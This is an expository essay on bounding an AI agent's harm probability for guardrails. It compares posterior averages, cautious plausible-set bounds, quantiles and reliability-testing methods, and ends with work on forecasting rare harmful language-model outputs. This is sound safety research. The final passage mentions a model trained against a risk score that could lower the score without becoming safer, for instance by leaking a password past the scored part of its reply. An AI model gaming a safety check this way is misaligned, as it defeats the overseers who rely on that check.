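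$$P(H=1 \mid a,x,\tau^*,D_t) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \,\in\, \text{plausible set}} P(H=1 \mid a,x,\tau,D_t).$$

The proof would also work for a simpler set of all hypotheses with a weight of at least $\alpha$. But that set could be empty if the weight were spread over thousands of hypotheses. The plausible set always contains at least the most probable hypothesis, and it is finite whenever $\alpha$ is above zero.

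After ten clean private runs, the hypotheses rank A, C, B. C's share is 0.0215/(0.968 + 0.0215) ≈ 0.0217, and B's is 0.010. The bound depends on $\alpha$ as follows.

| $\alpha$ | Plausible set | Cautious bound, private | Cautious bound, shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | A | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.02 | A, C | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 0.0009 | A, B, C | 0.20 | 0.90 |

At $\alpha = 0.05$ the cautious bound is below the averages for both kinds of folder (0.012 and 0.031), so a badly chosen $\alpha$ makes the cautious check less strict than one based on the average.

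At $\alpha = 0.02$ the bound is correct for the shared folder even if C is right, but the theorem does not guarantee this. It only limits the chance that the true hypothesis ever leaves the set to at most $\alpha/P(\tau^*)$, which is 2.2% if A is right, 25% if B is right and 100% if C is right. If C is right, there is a 14% chance of at least one harmful deletion in the first 15 private runs. A single one raises B's weight enough to push C below the cut-off, and the bound for shared folders then falls from 0.90 to 0.20.

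At $\alpha = 0.0009$, the chance of dropping the true hypothesis from the set is at most 4.5%, whichever hypothesis is true. But the set now also includes B, which raises the bound for private folders to 0.20, so a check with a threshold of 0.05 blocks deletions there as well. Twelve more clean private runs would remove B and bring the bound back down to 0.01. If the check blocks these deletions, though, the runs have to come from another source, such as a person deleting the files.

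Choosing $\alpha$ therefore means guessing the prior of a hypothesis that nobody has identified. Cohen and colleagues call this a main weakness of their results, along with realizability, and give no general advice on choosing $\alpha$.

### What the guarantee covers

The average is calibrated only across all the imaginary companies together, whereas the guarantee for the cautious bound at $\alpha = 0.0009$ holds for each kind of company separately. Of the 2,000 companies where C is true, C should drop out of the set of plausible hypotheses at no more than about 90, however long they run their agents.

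If the truth is in the plausible set, the bound also holds simultaneously for every action the agent could propose, so an agent that searches a million actions for one whose risk the check underestimates will find none. This is an advantage over calibration, which such a search can destroy.

The hypotheses do not have to predict which actions the agent will choose. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (Kirschner, Krause and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee of the same type in which the circumstances of each observation can depend on the past in any way. Only the outcomes, given those circumstances, must follow the true hypothesis.

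An action that passes the check can still cause harm. If the threshold is $c$, the chance that the next action passes and causes harm is at most $c + \delta$, because a passing action's harm probability is at most $c$ when the true hypothesis is in the set, and the true hypothesis has dropped out with probability at most $\delta$. With both at 0.05, the bound is 10%. Lowering only the threshold to 0.01 reduces the bound to 6%. Lowering $\delta$ to 0.01 as well reduces it to 2%, but the guarantee for C then requires $\alpha$ below 0.0002.

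Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that doesn't use the plausible set. It takes the largest product of posterior and harm probability from the i.i.d. rule and divides it by the floor:

$$P(H=1 \mid a,x,\tau^*,D_t) \;\le\; \frac{\max_\tau P(\tau \mid D_t)\,h(\tau)}{\delta\,P(\tau^*)}.$$

This follows because the numerator is at least $P(\tau^* \mid D_t)\,h(\tau^*)$ and, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true hypothesis has posterior at least $\delta P(\tau^*)$. The bound is loose because its divisor, $\delta P(\tau^*)$, is tiny. For the shared folder, with $\delta = 0.05$ and a prior of 0.02 on the true hypothesis, the bound is 0.0194/0.001 = 19.4, which is useless to the engineers because no probability can exceed 1. Collecting more data doesn't fix this, because for a private folder the bound stays near 10 however long the clean record gets.

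The cautious bound is much tighter, but Bengio and colleagues note that the plausible set is much harder to approximate than the posterior alone. The check requires the ranking of hypotheses, and it must search the set for the worst one before each action.

### How quickly the caution fades

If the bound stayed high forever, it would be safe but useless. Cohen and colleagues prove that it comes down for predictions whose outcomes the learner sees. Applied to harm, their theorem says that the squared gaps between the cautious bound and the true probability, added up over an endless record, have an expected total of at most

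$$\frac{1}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{P(\tau^*)} + 12\right).$$

With $\alpha = 0.0009$, the limit here is about 1.7 trillion, compared with 3.9 for the average if C is right. So the gap must eventually close, but the limit is too large to give a useful estimate of when. Cohen and colleagues call the cubic dependence on $\alpha$ unfortunate and don't know whether it can be improved.

In their toy test, the imitator did far better than the theorem guarantees. It recommended restaurants to three demanding clients of a travel agency, choosing among about half a million models of the human expert, one of which was exactly right. With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, it averaged about 487 requests for help per 32,768-step run, over 20 runs, and no client quit. But the imitator could always get an answer by asking, whereas a guardrail gets no data from the shared deletions it refuses, so C stays in the plausible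 set and the refusals continue. In the experiments by Bengio and colleagues, a small $\alpha$ made the guardrail reject almost every action.

### The conditions

The guarantee assumes exact posteriors, a countable set of hypotheses and realizability, which Bengio describes in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* as having a sufficiently broad prior. Realizability also has to hold for harm itself, because a hypothesis about whether harm gets recorded can fit the data just as well as one about whether harm happens.

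Exact posteriors matter because the check compares them with a very small number. If a neural network estimates C's weight as 0.0005 instead of 0.0215, C falls out of the set at $\alpha = 0.0009$, and nothing in the output reveals the error. Kirschner and colleagues show that one kind of approximation preserves the guarantee. Their version of the set drops a hypothesis when its likelihood is too far below the averaged probability of the record. Using a lower limit for that average drops fewer hypotheses, so the guarantee still holds and the bound becomes more cautious. Each hypothesis's own likelihood must still be exact.

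The countability condition points to a real problem with the plausible set, which is that a hypothesis can drop out of the set when it is split into similar variants. Suppose we replace C with ten variants, each with a prior of 0.002 and with harm probabilities for shared folders spread between 0.88 and 0.92. The average is still about 0.031, but each variant has a posterior of only about 0.002. At $\alpha = 0.02$ none of them is in the plausible set, and the cautious bound falls from 0.90 to 0.01. The i.i.d. rule fails in the same way, since A now has the largest product.

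The engineers can fix this by dividing $\alpha$ by ten. But if they split C into a continuum, with one hypothesis for every number between 0.88 and 0.92, each hypothesis has a prior of zero. No positive $\alpha$ is then below $\delta P(\tau^*)$, and the inverse posterior of the truth is infinite from the start, so Ville's inequality cannot bound it. The Beta prior for an unknown harm rate has the same problem because it gives each individual rate a probability of zero.

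The i.i.d. proof breaks at another step, where it uses Doob's theorem. The theorem can fail for a set of hypotheses whose total prior probability is zero, and in a continuum each hypothesis has zero prior probability on its own. Miller points out that we then can't know whether the posterior will converge to any particular hypothesis. In models with infinitely many parameters, the theorem can fail for many hypotheses even under a prior that seems well chosen.

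*Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019), also by Miller, compares Doob's theorem with a stronger one that Lorraine Schwartz proved in 1965. Her theorem covers every possible truth, provided that the prior gives positive weight to the hypotheses within any small relative entropy of that truth and that a further technical condition holds. The posterior then concentrates near the truth. This is not always enough for a safety check, because A and C count as near each other if the record hardly covers shared folders.

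### A set that works for a continuum

The argument from Ville's inequality does extend to continuous sets if the check compares each hypothesis with its own prior. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, show that the prior density of the truth divided by its posterior density is a martingale, and it starts at 1. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior density of the truth never falls below $\delta$ times its prior density. The check can keep every hypothesis that satisfies

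$$P(\tau \mid D_t) \ge \delta\,P(\tau),$$

reading both sides as densities where necessary, and take the highest harm probability among them. This removes the need to guess the prior of the truth. Splitting a hypothesis into similar variants also makes no difference, because the prior and the posterior shrink together.

For a single unknown harm rate with a uniform prior, ten harmless runs give a posterior density of $11(1-\theta)^{10}$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the set contains every rate up to 0.417, while the posterior average is 0.083. After 100 harmless runs, the highest rate in the set is 0.073 and the average is 0.0098. *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (2020) applies the same idea to an unknown function, which could describe how the risk changes with a file's age. In that setting, a poor prior makes the set wider but doesn't invalidate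 it.

In the three-hypothesis example with $\delta = 0.05$, this set initially contains A, B and C, and B drops out after 15 clean private runs instead of 22. The drawback is that even a very improbable hypothesis can determine the bound. Suppose the list also includes a hypothesis with a prior of one in a billion that matches A on private folders but makes harm certain for any shared deletion. Private runs never lower its posterior relative to its prior, so it stays in the set and the bound for shared folders is 1. The plausible set would exclude this hypothesis and so give no protection if it were true. The choice between the two sets therefore depends on whether a low prior should be enough to dismiss an untested danger.

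### Caution without a maximum

One argument for using the worst case instead of the average is that an agent that optimises hard can exploit the average. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers an agent that earns reward but is penalised for actions to which a model of a trusted person assigns low probability. A full Bayesian average leaves some probability on strange behaviour, which the agent can exploit. If the model instead uses the lowest probability over a set of plausible hypotheses, any one of them can rule the behaviour out. The drawback is that there may be no useful behaviour that every plausible hypothesis allows.

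Cohen, who helped develop the worst-case rule, has since worked on an alternative that keeps the average. In Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, the real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a reward of $-L$ is possible, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose. Whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent doesn't cause an event on its own before a mentor has, if the event has a short enough description. They also prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, almost all the time. Both results again assume realizability.

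To compare this with the cautious bound, suppose that $L$ is 100, that a harmful deletion brings −100 forever and that a harmless one brings 1. The expected value of deleting is then about −0.2 in a private folder and −2.1 in a shared one. If deleting is the only option, the agent handles the private folder itself and leaves the shared one to the mentor. This decision requires neither a plausible set nor $\alpha$, but it does depend on C's weight. If C's prior were 0.002 instead of 0.02, the value for the shared folder would be −0.4 and the agent would go ahead. The cautious bound at $\alpha = 0.0009$ would still be 0.90, because C's weight would still be above the cut-off. However, the chance of C ever dropping out could be as high as 45% with this smaller prior.

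## How the average and the bound compare in tests

The theorems behind the cautious bound limit how often a check underestimates a risk, but they don't show how many harmless actions the check blocks or whether the average would do as well in practice. Bengio and colleagues compared the average and the bound in a small simulation called the exploding bandit. (A bandit is a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown payoffs, like a gambler at a row of slot machines.) As of October 2026, this appears to be the only published test that compares these guardrails.

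### The exploding bandit

In each episode the agent chooses among ten actions. Each action has a random selection of ten possible features, which the agent can see. A hidden vector of ten random bits, $v^*$, determines which features pay. If $f_a$ is the feature vector of action $a$, the reward follows a normal distribution with variance 1,

$$r(a) \sim \mathcal{N}(f_a \cdot v^*,\, 1),$$

so the mean reward is the number of the action's features that pay.

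Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden vectors is a hypothesis, and the agent starts by giving them equal weight. It updates the weights after each reward, which also changes its predictions for actions it hasn't tried. The agent favours actions with a higher expected reward but chooses partly at random.

The bandit explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold, and this ends the episode. Bengio and colleagues set the threshold to the expected value of the highest mean reward among the ten actions, which is about 4.1. An action with a mean reward of 2 has about a 1.7% chance of causing an explosion, compared with 13% for a mean of 3, 45% for a mean of 4 and 81% for a mean of 5. The most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous, which imitates cases where a user's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

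An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects every action. Each of the four guardrails has a limit $c$ on the estimated harm probability. One uses the average, another uses the cautious bound, and a third uses the rule for i.i.d. data. The fourth uses the true harm probability, to show what a guardrail could achieve with perfect knowledge. Bengio and colleagues plotted the mean deaths (explosions) and rewards over 10,000 episodes for several values of $c$ and $\alpha$.

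| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True harm probability | Near zero for small $c$, high at $c = 0.1$ | Generally higher than with the average |
| Average | Zero for small $c$, frequent for larger $c$ | Generally lower than with the true probability |
| Cautious bound, $\alpha$ near 1 | Frequent | Higher as $\alpha$ rises, until early deaths at $c = 0.1$ begin to reduce it |
| Cautious bound, middling $\alpha$ | Similar to the average | Similar to the average |
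| Cautious bound, $\alpha$ near 0 | Low | Low, even for larger $c$ |
| I.i.d. rule | Low | Low |

At intermediate values of $\alpha$, the cautious bound sometimes led to more deaths and less reward than the average, and sometimes the reverse, so the test gives no clear reason to prefer the bound. The i.i.d. rule was about as conservative as the cautious bound with a small $\alpha$. The i.i.d. rule's assumptions fail here because the agent's choices change as it learns, and because two hidden vectors describe the same bandit if no action has the feature on which they differ.

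The first step of an episode shows why a small $\alpha$ blocks so many actions. All 1,024 hypotheses have equal weight at that point, so if $\alpha$ is below 1/1,024, the plausible set includes the vector in which every feature adds 1 to an action's mean reward. With $c = 0.1$, only actions with at most two features pass under that vector. In about 57% of episodes, none of the ten actions has so few, and the episode ends before the agent has learned anything. A check on the average lets through actions with up to four features, and fewer than 1% of episodes end this way. The theorem's guarantee at $\delta = 0.05$ requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, so every setting the guarantee covers has this problem.

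Even the cheating guardrail had many deaths at $c = 0.1$, because the risks add up over an episode. If every one of the 25 steps carried the maximum permitted risk of 0.1, the chance of surviving would be 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.07 (hence the 93% risk of harm mentioned earlier). In this bandit, mean rewards are whole numbers, and the riskiest action that passes has a 1.7% chance of exploding. Repeating it 25 times gives about a 35% chance of death. To keep the risk over 25 steps below 5% in general, the limit for each step must be about 0.002.

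### How often the bound was too low

In another 10,000 episodes, the agent chose actions uniformly at random, without refusals or deaths. Bengio and colleagues counted how often the cautious bound overestimated the true harm probability. The theorem guarantees that this frequency is at least $1 - 1{,}024\,\alpha$, which is negative once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.001. At larger values of $\alpha$, the actual frequency was far above this minimum.

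However, for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the bound was usually too low when $\alpha$ was large. The high overall frequency came from less dangerous actions. A likely reason is that dangerous actions have unusually many features that raise their reward. If four of an action's five features raise its reward, most hypotheses still give it a lower mean reward until the data rule them out, and a large $\alpha$ keeps only a few hypotheses in the set. Engineers who test a guardrail should therefore measure its errors on dangerous actions separately.

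Bengio describes these simulations as toy settings where exact Bayesian calculations are possible. They also favour both methods. The simulation draws the hidden vector from the same uniform distribution that the agent uses as its prior, so the average is calibrated by construction. The true hypothesis is always on the list, as the cautious bound requires. The results show the guardrails' trade-off between deaths and reward under these conditions, but not what happens when the prior is poor, the true hypothesis is not on the list or a neural network approximates the posterior.

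### False hypotheses that the data cannot remove

A guardrail can also become less cautious fairly easily in the bandit, because actions share features and rewards from permitted actions usually give information about forbidden ones. The file agent gets no such information, so even if hypothesis A is right, C can keep the cautious check blocking shared deletions indefinitely.

Bengio and colleagues list this as the first open problem for their approach. A simple false hypothesis can fit an arbitrarily large data set and still predict harm from a harmless action. They suggest relying on a mentor, a trusted person or program that demonstrates harmless behaviour.

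A few demonstrations would be enough to lower the file agent's bound. If a person deletes files in two shared folders without harm, C drops out of the plausible set at $\alpha = 0.0009$, and the bound for shared folders falls from 0.90 to 0.20. Ten more harmless deletions remove B and lower the bound to 0.01.

But this assumes that the person's deletions are comparable with the agent's. Suppose the person first asks each team which files it still needs. The deletions are then safe because of information the check doesn't have, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if the agent deleted files without asking. The check would still lower its estimate of the probability that the agent's deletions cause harm, unless its hypotheses distinguish between deleting files after asking and deleting them without asking.

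### When to ask the mentor

The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* decides for itself when to ask. It ranks its hypotheses about the world by posterior weight and keeps the top ones until their total weight exceeds a fraction $\beta$. After the ten private runs, it would keep only A with $\beta = 0.95$, and both A and C with 0.98. It then finds the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across the hypotheses it kept.

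Before acting, the agent draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor from its posteriors, then calculates the reward the mentor would earn if both were right. The mentor chooses the action if this reward exceeds the worst-case value of the agent's own plan by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least about as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. In one of their examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between actions with rewards of 1 and 0.5. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, so it does more than copy the mentor.

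Their safety result depends on the same kind of unrefuted hypothesis that causes overcaution. Take any event $E$ that has never happened, such as the deletion of a payroll database. Consider a hypothesis $\tau_E$ that agrees with the truth until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can count against $\tau_E$ relative to the truth before $E$ occurs. As long as $\tau_E$ is among the hypotheses the agent keeps, any plan that causes $E$ immediately has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor. If the mentor causes $E$ and rewards continue, the data refute $\tau_E$ and the agent may do the same later. The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ before the mentor has done so is at most

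$$\frac{1-\beta}{P(\tau_E)}.$$

If $\tau_E$ has a prior of 0.002, for example, keeping this probability below 5% requires $\beta$ to be at least 0.9999. The engineers don't need to describe $E$ in advance, but a program must be able to recognise it within the computing limits that define the agent's hypotheses. The results also assume that the true process is among those hypotheses. The agent is practical to compute only with very simple hypotheses, and the performance results hold only in the limit, with no estimate of how long learning takes. Cohen and Hutter note that no agent can guarantee low total losses in every environment, because some environments contain traps from which it can't recover.

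Cohen and colleagues' imitator asks for help more often when its plausible models disagree more. Suppose one model of a person gives deleting a folder a probability of 0.7 and skipping it 0.3, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The imitator takes the lower figure for each action, so it deletes with probability 0.1, skips with probability 0.3 and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.6.

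Cohen and colleagues prove that the cubes of these asking probabilities have a finite expected sum, so requests become rare in the long run. They also prove that events that would be extremely unlikely with the person in control stay unlikely with the imitator, if the world responds the same way to both and the true model stays in the plausible set. The second guarantee is extremely weak numerically. With two actions, $\alpha = 0.0009$ and a prior of 0.02 on the true model, the formula's upper bound on an event's probability is below 1, even for a single step, only if the event's probability with the person in control has thousands of zeros after the decimal point. Their restaurant test is better evidence than this formula that the method can work.

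A mentor may not be available. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied an agent that either carries out a task or abstains for a reward of zero. The task can bring an arbitrarily large loss, but its reward can't change faster than a fixed rate as the input changes. Their algorithm acts only inside a trusted region, and only where the evidence does not already establish harm. When inputs are i.i.d., its average shortfall per decision compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero. The limit on the rate of change matters because it lets the agent use mild losses to anticipate severe ones at nearby inputs. Under hypothesis C, the risk jumps from 0.01 to 0.90 between private and shared folders, with no intermediate risk for the agent to learn from.

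### Between the average and the maximum

Other rules, such as a posterior quantile, give high-risk hypotheses more influence than the average does, without letting a single one determine the estimate. The 95% quantile is the lowest harm probability such that hypotheses at or below it have at least 95% of the weight. In the shared folder case, A alone has 96.8%, so the 95% quantile is 0.01. A and B together have only 97.8%, so moving to the 98% quantile raises the estimate ninetyfold, to 0.90.

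A quantile also ignores how bad the remaining cases are. The 95% quantile would still be 0.01 if C made harm certain. The tail mean corrects this by averaging over the worst part of the posterior. To find the mean of the worst 5%, take all of C's weight (0.0215), all of B's (0.0102) and enough of A's (0.0183) to make 0.05:

$$\frac{0.0215 \times 0.90 + 0.0102 \times 0.20 + 0.0183 \times 0.01}{0.05} \approx 0.43.$$

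Financial risk managers use both rules for losses, under the names value at risk and expected shortfall.

| Rule | Private folder | Shared folder |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.012 | 0.031 |
| 95% quantile | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 98% quantile | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 0.049 | 0.43 |
| Cautious bound, $\alpha = 0.0009$ | 0.20 | 0.90 |

With a threshold of 0.05, the average and the 95% quantile allow both deletions, and the cautious bound blocks both. The 98% quantile and the tail mean block only the shared deletion, although the tail mean barely allows the private one.

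The tail mean is the highest average possible after redistributing the posterior weights without multiplying any of them by more than 20. This makes it a reasonable choice for engineers who trust their weights only to within a factor of about 20. Widening the tail to 100% gives the ordinary average, and narrowing it to 2% gives the maximum, 0.90.

Splitting C into similar variants barely affects the tail mean, because the variants together have the same weight C had. The tail mean also works for a continuous harm rate. With a uniform prior and ten harmless runs, the average harm rate is 0.083, the 95% quantile is 0.24 and the tail mean over the worst 5% is 0.30.

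Neither the quantile nor the tail mean has the cautious bound's guarantee, which holds whichever hypothesis is true. At a company where C is true, the tail mean of 0.43 is less than half the real risk. Both rules also depend directly on the posterior weights. If C's prior were 0.002 instead of 0.02, the 98% quantile for the shared folder would be 0.01 and the tail mean would be about 0.09. Bengio and colleagues included neither rule in their simulation, so it is unknown how many deaths and how much reward each would produce there.

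## Estimating harm rates from counts of observed failures

The rules compared so far all need a list of hypotheses with a prior weight on each. Reliability engineers, who assess systems such as aircraft controls and nuclear shutdown software, often assume only that every run has the same unknown probability $\theta$ of doing harm, independently of the other runs. They run the system many times, count the failures, and work out which values of $\theta$ could plausibly have produced that count. They don't need to know why a deletion loses files.

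### The bound from a clean record

If the harm rate is $\theta$, the probability of $n$ harmless runs in a row is $(1-\theta)^n$. The engineers reject every rate at which this probability is below 5%. The highest rate they can't reject solves $(1-\theta)^n = 0.05$:

$$\theta_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation holds because $\ln(1-\theta)$ is close to $-\theta$ for small rates and $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

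| Harmless runs | 95% upper limit on the harm rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 0.0030 |
| 29,956 | 0.0001 |

After ten clean deletions in private folders, the upper limit on the harm rate is 26%, while the average over hypotheses A, B and C was 1.2%. Most of the gap comes from the prior, which gave A a weight of 0.90 before the agent had deleted anything. Without a prior, it takes 29,956 clean runs to show that the harm rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one run causes harm, the number of runs needed rises to about 47,400.

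The 95% means that a system with a rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of producing a clean record, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, but calculating that probability requires a prior.

The 5% also applies to a single test planned in advance. An agent with a harm rate of 0.001 has a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 2,995 clean runs. If its developers throw away each failed test and start again, the agent has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

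### Why testing alone can't show very high reliability

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) applied this kind of reasoning to software whose failure could kill people. A common requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

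They assumed a constant failure rate and a prior meant to represent complete ignorance. If the software has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another $t$ hours is then

$$P(\text{no failure for } t \text{ more hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

Setting $t = t_0$ gives a probability of one half. A record of 1,000 hours without failure therefore supports an even chance of another 1,000. For an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, the engineers would need a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years on one machine.

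A stronger prior helps only by making up for testing that wasn't done. In the simplest case, a prior equivalent to $h$ hours of failure-free operation replaces $t_0$ with $t_0 + h$. For the median to reach a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, the prior has to contribute the other 999,000. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that an assessor who reaches this median essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

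If a development method has succeeded on all ten earlier products, and the assessor started with no opinion about it, the expected chance of success on the next product is only 11/12. Fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most frequent failures show up first. In one command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Each fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another run without failures before they can trust the repaired program.

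The same problem arises in testing self-driving cars. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far these cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. Other comparisons require hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock estimated that existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive these distances.

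Counting a more frequent event can shorten the test. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to the RAND study on an engineering mailing list, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. About a million miles would then be enough, which 100 cars could drive in a year at 10,000 miles each. Seat belts and air bags would still stop many crashes from becoming fatal. Similarly, the engineers could count every restored backup as a warning about the file agent. This works only if the frequent event keeps the same relation to the rare one. An agent that rarely triggers a restore might still destroy files that have no backup.

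### Stating only part of a prior

A prior can reduce the amount of testing needed, but few assessors can justify a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every range of harm rates. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and their co-authors use conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor states one or two facts about the prior, and the method finds the worst prior that fits them.

Suppose the engineers want to claim that the file agent's harm rate in private folders is at most $p = 0.001$. The developers aimed for $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, and the assessor has confidence $q = 0.8$ that they reached it, perhaps because deleted files go to a recovery bin that somebody tested separately. The assessor says nothing else about how the probability is spread, so infinitely many priors are consistent with this judgment.

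With a clean record, higher rates lose more weight than lower ones. The worst place for the favourable 80% is therefore exactly at $\varepsilon$, where it gains the least from the test. The worst place for the other 20% is just above $p$. There the claim is false, but a clean record is still as likely as it can be when the claim is false. Bayes' rule on these two points gives the lowest confidence in the claim that any permitted prior could produce:

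$$P(\theta \le p \mid n \text{ harmless runs}) \;\ge\; \frac{q(1-\varepsilon)^n}{q(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-q)(1-p)^n}.$$

After 1,000 clean runs, the first point has weight 0.8 × 0.905 = 0.724 and the second has 0.2 × 0.368 = 0.074. The confidence is 0.724/(0.724 + 0.074), or about 91%. It reaches 95% after 1,731 clean runs.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.0001 | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence that it is at most 0.001 |
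|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

The zero-failure bound needs 2,995 runs for the same limit, although its 95% means something different. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. An assessor who is already 90% confident that a car meets a goal a hundred times stricter than human-level safety needs 69 million miles without a death to show that it is as safe as a human driver, compared with 476 million for an assessor who is 10% confident. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that the method could make road testing feasible for an assessor who already has high confidence in the car.

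No amount of failure-free testing supports a claim stricter than $\varepsilon$, because the stated facts allow all the favourable weight to sit exactly at $\varepsilon$. After a failure, the worst place for that weight moves from $\varepsilon$ to the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, because an agent with that rate is the least likely to have failed. If this lowest rate is one in a million, one harmful run raises the required total from 1,731 runs to about 8,470.

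Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst prior depends on the question. The two-point prior above is the worst for confidence in the claim, but a guardrail that uses the average harm probability needs the worst prior for that average. After ten clean runs, the two-point prior gives an average of 0.00028. Moving the unfavourable 20% of the probability from 0.001 to about 0.1 still fits everything the assessor said, but it raises the average to 0.0081, 29 times as high. An engineer who reused the first prior for the guardrail would think the estimate was cautious when it was far too low.

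### Forecasting failures that the test is too small to contain

Counting failures treats all runs without a failure alike, even though some come closer to failure than others. Evaluators can measure this difference in language models because the same request can produce different responses, and each harmful response has some probability. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast failures in a deployment from a much smaller evaluation.

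For each query in the evaluation, they measure the elicitation probability $p$, the probability that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores approximately follow

$$\ln(\text{share of queries with a score above } s) \approx A + Bs.$$

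Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. On the fitted line, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here 4/6. The forecast elicitation probability is then about $10^{-2.7}$ (0.002) for the worst query in 10,000 and about $10^{-1.8}$ (0.017) for the worst in 100,000. The evaluation of 1,000 queries might contain no harmful response.

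Tests of the method used 100,000 model-written queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each test forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from a sample of 100 to 1,000. The tests covered two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. Most measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so a developer who relies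 on a single forecast could be badly wrong.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful response across a whole deployment, which can be high even when no single query is risky. With 1,000 evaluation queries, their forecasts of this total risk were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude. They did not study evaluations that differ in kind from the deployment, and their largest deployments were small enough to test directly.

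### Successors in 2026

Measuring a small elicitation probability by repeated sampling takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to reduce the number needed. The method alters the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, samples from this unsafe version, and weights each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose the original model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version once in ten. Among 500 responses from the unsafe version, about 50 are harmful, with an average weight of 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.0001. The original model would probably have produced no harmful responses in 500 attempts.

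In their tests, checking one response per request missed much of the risk. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next word. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful response to 74% of them. For another model, Phi-4, one harmless-looking paraphrase raised the estimated probability of a harmful response from about one in a million to 0.19. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about other wordings. The method needs access to the model's weights, and its estimates are wrong to the extent that the model judging which responses are harmful makes mistakes.

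Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identify three sources of error in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. The first is sampling noise. The second arises when the highest scores follow a curve instead of a line. The third is rare kinds of input that appear in deployment but not in the evaluation, and it always makes the forecast too low. Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest probability, across real user prompts marked as toxic, that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

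Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until the forecast fits. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model must not reveal a password, and by a factor of 14 in a simulated maze with rare traps. In both, training also lowered the worst risk. But a model trained against a risk score can lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password after the part of its reply that the score covers. Schwarzer and Niekum checked longer replies for this and found no leaks, but they recommend that anyone using the method run such checks.

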